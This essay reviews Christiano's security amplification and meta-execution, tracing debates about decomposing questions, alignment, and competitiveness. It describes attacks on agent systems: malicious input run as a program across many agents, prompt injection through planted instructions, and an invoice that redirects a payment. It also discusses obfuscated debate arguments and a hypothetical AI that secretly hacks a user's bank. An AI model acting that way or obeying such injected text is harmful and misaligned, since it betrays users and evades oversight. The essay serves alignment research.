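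This only works if subquestions really are simpler than the questions they come from. One of Christiano's methods for choosing a question, which he uses half the time, is to take a random question and pick one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about whether [a] caused the Great Depression, or from one about whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to a subquestion Q′, then

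µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

So Q′ must be simpler than the original question if the original accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the total in brackets. When N is 16, this fraction is 1/32, and each subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original. If 64 equally likely questions could have led to Q′, then Q′ is at least twice as likely as any of them, and so at least one bit simpler. With only eight such questions, the formula doesn't show that Q′ is simpler.

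Christiano also considered how to test whether simple questions are safe. One person writing a question every 30 seconds in a 40-hour week produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce about 2 million. Deliberately looking for attacks might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. He thought it feasible to check the equivalent of 100 million random questions, and would be surprised if that turned up an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) contain no attack, and quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits).

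The approach has an advantage over ordinary testing. If attacks are rarer than one in 10⁸ under µ, then no question of less than about 27 bits is an attack, even if an adversary chose it. But the agents would have to reduce everything to questions that simple, and would lose some abilities as a result. Christiano also expected someone to find a better definition of complexity, and wrote of his own that "there's no way that this is the right definition to use".

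### Fooling the whole without fooling a part

The argument also assumes that a group stays cooperative as long as every member does. An objection by the commenter eric_langlois challenges this assumption. It won $3,000 in Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a contest for evidence that his approach was doomed.

The objection starts from meta-execution's ability to run any computer program. A particular group of agents might not have this ability, but complex systems often acquire it by accident. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue on the website gwern.net, collects examples from software and warns that attackers can use this accidental ability against the rest of a system. eric_langlois's best example is return-oriented programming, in which an attacker who can't add code to a program, but has some control over the order in which its code runs, can often combine fragments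 of that code into a new program.

A system of agents that can answer general questions may be open to the same kind of attack. The agents would in effect run the malicious input as a program. Each agent would handle a few harmless messages, but the system as a whole would do what the attacker wanted. William Saunders added that people might have to accept this risk and hope that malicious inputs are hard to find. Agents that see less of the input are less able to notice that it is malicious, so limiting what each agent sees in order to protect it may make the whole system less secure.

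The objection doesn't show that every such system is insecure. A system can correctly work out what a malicious program would output without obeying it, and the attacker also needs the system to act on the result. But the agents in meta-execution choose their next step partly based on what they learn about the input, so an attacker has a way to influence what they do.

Designers of AI agents now face a practical version of this problem, because agents read web pages and emails in which attackers can plant instructions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which a planning model writes a complete plan from the user's request before the agent opens any outside material. The planner never sees what the agent's tools return. A separate model reads untrusted text but can't change the plan. If a later request needs an earlier result, the planner sees only a description of it, much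 as an agent in meta-execution sees a pointer. FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), similarly hides data from its planner in variables and uses an isolated model to extract information from them. Both systems come from work on computer security, and their designers don't compare them to meta-execution.

Hiding the data from the planner is not enough to make the system secure. Girrens and Wang give the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. The planner never reads the invoice and correctly plans to pay it, so the money goes to the attacker. The attack succeeds even though no model has obeyed a malicious instruction and the attacker didn't need to turn the system into a computer.

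SPA therefore also labels each piece of data by how much the system can trust it, and rejects plans that let untrusted data determine a sensitive action. With this safeguard, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents under this kind of attack. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require acting on outside information. On a version where agents reuse results from earlier requests, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, and task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

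SPA also addresses an easier problem than meta-execution would. It can treat the user's request as trusted and let one model read all of it, and fixed rules determine which data may affect which actions. Security amplification was also meant to protect agents that have to judge a stranger's argument, where the untrusted text must be able to change the answer.

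## Why the work was set aside

In 2016, Christiano thought capability amplification was an unlikely choice for machine-learning researchers who wanted to work on alignment, and recommended it to philosophically inclined people looking for a neglected problem. His biggest uncertainty about meta-execution was whether it could work at all while keeping the agents aligned. Even if it did, he expected that people would struggle to tell whether it made a system more or less secure.

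He had spent part of a summer trying out meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. He came away more optimistic about the ideas, but ambivalent about whether they offered a practical way to automate programming soon.

By early 2019, Christiano had added a note to the security post saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him but that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work." He didn't date or explain the note. The most likely reasons are two difficulties he discussed in 2018, though this is an inference. One is that the people running the procedure must know which kinds of optimisation to avoid, and they can't learn this from meta-execution. The other is that some human abilities are lost when a task is split into pieces.

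### Skills that don't come apart

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on much of Christiano's work, gave the standard example of the second difficulty. A translator has learned from many French sentences and their English versions. The translator can translate a new sentence but can't see how this skill works, and so can't tell a group of helpers how to do the same job a few words at a time.

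Christiano proposed dividing the task anyway, to keep every question too simple to contain an attack. No translator would see a whole sentence, and he accepted that the translations would get worse. After enough rounds, the agents might know no French and have nothing better to suggest than consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer", a person who can respond only to the billion most common questions.

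Whether the loss of skills is acceptable depends on universality, meaning whether enough copies of the impoverished overseer could together become arbitrarily capable. If they could, the loss might not matter much, because the group could learn French from books and translators, store what it had learned, and use it later. Outside sources can mislead, so some danger would return, but Christiano hoped to have at least separated it from the problem of training the agent. If the copies could not get past some level of capability, further amplification would not help.

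If people are universal, someone could record human answers to all the simple questions in a giant lookup table, and a machine that consulted the table often enough could behave as intelligently as we liked. Christiano called such a set of questions a core for reasoning. Some core must exist if people are universal at all, because the set of every question a person could put into words in a lifetime would be one. Finding a small core is much harder, and he thought it a natural problem for researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave about even odds that amplification, if it worked well, would use a core people understood rather than a messy one learned from human behaviour. But he had no argument that a small enough core exists, so security amplification depended on a guess about human thought.

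Dai then applied the translation example to corrigibility. Helping someone involves modelling them, noticing when a request is ambiguous, and weighing what they asked for against what they would want. People can't fully explain how they do any of this, so an overseer who works only on fragments might become too literal and misread requests without realising it. Learning these skills from outside humans raises the same dilemma, because large chunks of interaction might corrupt the teacher and small chunks would omit much of what needs to be learned.

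Christiano replied that a misunderstanding is different from a failure of corrigibility. Dai had imagined an AI told to make money that secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would object. Christiano considered this incompetence, and said the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the hack because it knew the user would correct it. He expected a competent agent to avoid the mistake, and he thought the user could still correct the system after a mistake of this size. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't remove Dai's worry. An overseer that has lost much of its understanding of people still has to become competent before its mistakes become serious, and that again depends on universality.

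### Safe or competitive

Ajeya Cotra, who had written a summary of iterated amplification, said the hope was to keep an AI aligned while it achieved state-of-the-art performance. Dai objected in 2018 that if people divided the tasks finely enough to keep the AI aligned, it would not be competitive.

Christiano replied that he wanted safe counterparts only to particular techniques, namely ordinary reinforcement learning and the method behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. He excluded learning from a human translator because the translator is a source of data that might do harm, as a message from aliens might. Anyone who relies on such a source has to deal with that danger, with or without AI. He considered a problem out of scope if it would still arise with a secure human in the AI's place. He agreed that Cotra's wording was slightly misleading if humans count as a harmful source.

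Dai's next example was creative insight. He argued that reinforcement learning would presumably achieve it one day, but that people can't break it into smaller tasks because they can't say where their ideas come from. Christiano replied that if reinforcement learning can discover creative behaviour, amplification from a small core can too. AlphaZero searches a small part of the tree of possible moves, trains a network to imitate the result of that search quickly, and then uses the network to search deeper. Amplification could have the same structure. Christiano said the hard part was doing this without introducing harmful optimisation.

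Dai still couldn't see a limit to what Christiano's approach had to compete with. A reinforcement learner's network might come to imitate any other AI, and then competing with the learner would mean competing with every other AI too. Christiano answered that he had to match the optimisation done by the learning algorithm, not whatever the trained agent later decided to do.

That position is coherent, but it promises much less than Cotra's summary did. It also became less relevant in one respect. Christiano had said that imitating human expertise, among other things, raised different problems from the ones he was working on, but the strongest systems of the following years were language models, which begin by learning from huge amounts of human writing.

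### The experiment of 2018

In October 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, which reported the main test of the training loop. They trained neural networks on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of points.

In another of the five tasks, the network must work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied to a list many times. This question can be split into smaller ones. To find out where ten shuffles send an item, you ask where five send it, and then where five more send the result. Simple programs stood in for the human expert and demonstrated how to split the questions. A second network learned to imitate those demonstrations, and the main network learned from the answers that the splitting produced.

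The main network learned all five tasks, at most modestly slower than networks trained directly on correct answers. So amplification and distillation can work together, at least on problems with a known, clean decomposition. The experiment left out most of what made the 2016 scheme distinctive. The network could read the whole problem, with no pointers to hide parts of it, and nobody tried to attack the system. The experiment also didn't address the translator's problem, because every task came with a known decomposition.

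### Two limits

Christiano's fullest account of what had gone wrong is a comment answering a reader's question, *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* The reader had noticed that many posts in the *Iterated Amplification* sequence were from 2018 and asked whether Christiano had moved on. The exchange probably took place between March and December 2021, because the reader cited an article from that March and Christiano promised to write soon about work that he published that December.

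Christiano still considered iterated amplification a plausible way to train superhuman systems, though nobody had fully worked it out and each version was unsatisfactory in some way. He named two limits and had written about some of these issues before 2018, but he couldn't tell then whether they would require a fundamental change or only adjustments.

The first limit is what he called inaccessible information, which is information a model has learned but that we have no good way to get out of it. We can train a model to predict what someone will say tomorrow because we can check the prediction then. We can't check a report of what that person is privately thinking, even if the model has learned to infer it well. A model trained on vast amounts of data may pick up many such patterns that no tree of people asking each other questions would uncover. An AI that acts on this knowledge could outperform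 one limited to what the tree can work out. The translator has the same problem on a small scale, with knowledge that produces good results but can't be laid out for inspection.

The second limit is on the size of the tree. It comes from research on debate, a method in which two AIs argue and a human judges. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate with Christiano, described a problem she called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater might offer an argument with a thousand steps, one of them false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false step. Challenging a step at random has a one in a thousand chance of hitting it, so the judge will almost certainly see a sound step and believe the argument.

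A tree of questions has the same weakness, since every visible part can look fine while the whole is wrong. Christiano still thought a tree could be arbitrarily large compared with what the overseer could follow, but it now seemed to him that the models' ability limited its size. This seriously restricts a scheme that was supposed to get great ability out of weak agents by using more of them.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which eases the second limit. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability, so it doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a probability to dispute, and the debate continues from there. For the thousand-step argument, the estimator could give every step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent and the argument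 needs them all, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of holding.

The method's main restriction is that its guarantee covers only arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny differences in probability. The argument in the earlier example does depend on them, because raising each probability from 99.9% to 100% would raise the conclusion from 37% to certainty. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that is less sensitive to such differences, and some true claims may not have one. The result is also about debate, and it may not carry over to meta-execution, where no opponent is looking for weak points.

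### What came next

The two limits led Christiano to imitative generalization, which he saw as "pretty contiguous with IDA". The method addresses the difference between the questions people can answer, which provide the training data, and the questions they care about. A model trained on questions people can answer may learn to give the answer a human would give, even when it has learned enough to give a better one. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* presents the method as a possible way to narrow the gap between what a model has learned and what people can train it to answer.

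Suppose that in a set of labelled dog photos every husky happens to be standing on snow. A network might learn that snow means husky, and then fail on a husky in a garden. Imitative generalization has the computer search for a set of notes, z, that would help a person label the photos. It looks for the notes that maximise

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where xᵢ is a photo and yᵢ its label. The first term measures how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing the data, and the second measures how well the person predicts the labels when using them. "Huskies look like wolves" and "huskies stand on snow" may fit the training photos equally well, but a person finds the first more believable as a rule about dogs. People then use the winning notes to label new photos, and a model learns to imitate them.

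This lets a machine find patterns in data that people would have missed, which helps with the first limit. But on a hard subject the notes could run to millions of pages, and people would need something like amplification to use them. Christiano said that the new method is limited by HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, in basically the same way as the old one, and that it clearly didn't handle every case.

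The hardest cases became the subject of *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report that Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu published in December 2021 at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded that year. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may well know about the theft, but if we train it to answer questions about the diamond, it could learn to report either what it knows or what a person watching the video would believe. These answers are the same in every case that people can check, so the training data fits both.

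Christiano's way of working explains much of this progression. He would propose a training strategy that seemed to avoid catastrophe in every case identified so far, then look for a new case, even an unlikely one, in which it failed. In the same discussion he considered recursive reward modelling, which judges an AI's actions partly by their results and so allows the AI to use abilities its overseers don't understand. He saw fairly clearly how it could fail, but thought it quite plausible that the failures would appear only long after AI had "fundamentally changed the game". He preferred not to rely on that, and called this a methodological choice that most other researchers didn't share.

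Christiano moved on from iterated amplification because he could describe situations in which it would fall short, not because it had failed in practice. Someone who wanted a method that would probably work for the next few generations of AI might have continued working on it given the same evidence.

His later research moved further from the 2016 programme. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay sceptical of most alignment research, describes his work on "heuristic arguments" as an attempt to solve alignment through abstruse mathematical proofs. The aim was to find formal ways to estimate how a model will behave when a full proof isn't feasible. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

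### Neglect, and what replaced it

Security amplification and meta-execution faded from discussion even faster than the wider scheme. A commenter on the security post searched LessWrong for both terms and found one passing reference in three years. The commenter wondered whether people no longer thought the problem important, had run out of ideas, or were too few to work on every problem. The only person to reply described the approach as building "a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents" and doubted that such a bureaucracy would behave well. This explains only one reader's loss of interest. Both posts were also missing from the sequence's overview at one point, which probably made them harder to find.

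In 2024 Dai asked why companies were not deploying amplification or debate. Google's Gemini 1.5 could answer questions about inputs of more than a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than a human rater could read for each answer. Yet its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers. Dai suggested that ordinary feedback might be generalising well beyond the cases people had checked. Alternatively, developers might not have invested enough in amplification and debate, which might also be too costly or not work.

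One commenter thought that developers were in effect relying on generalisation, and that this would cause big problems if a model were scheming. They also suggested that a model trained on short inputs might need only about 1,000 carefully judged long ones. With a budget of $2 million, a company could spend $2,000 on each, which might buy ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. If that is right, a company can get a long way by paying experts to read everything, and has little reason to build a tree of people who each read a fragment. But someone who had worked on early feedback training for Gemini reported that larger models were better at exploiting the learned scoring system, and that the team had to keep collecting new comparisons. The first commenter doubted that scale made this worse.

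Another participant expected AI models to take over most of the judging, with people writing the instructions. Anthropic had trained models on this kind of feedback since 2022. Like amplification, this method uses AI to extend human judgment, but it doesn't require anyone to break a question down or hide parts of it from the judge.

Researchers were still arguing about the delay after 2024. One defender of debate and related methods thought the main bottleneck, and possibly the only one, was the models' ability. The defender compared these methods to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which also had to wait for better models before it worked well. On that view, Christiano's family of methods came too early. That may be true of debate, but the argument is weaker for meta-execution, because a more capable model can read more of the problem at once and gains less from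 working on it in fragments.

The inductive part of the plan still has some supporters. One forum writer argued that current models are already well aligned and can monitor successors that are only slightly smarter, which can then monitor the next generation. As evidence, the writer cited an experiment in which people with little expertise, helped by AI, supervised a stronger misaligned model. But the experiment tests a single step, and Christiano's original difficulty was showing that nothing important would be lost over many steps.
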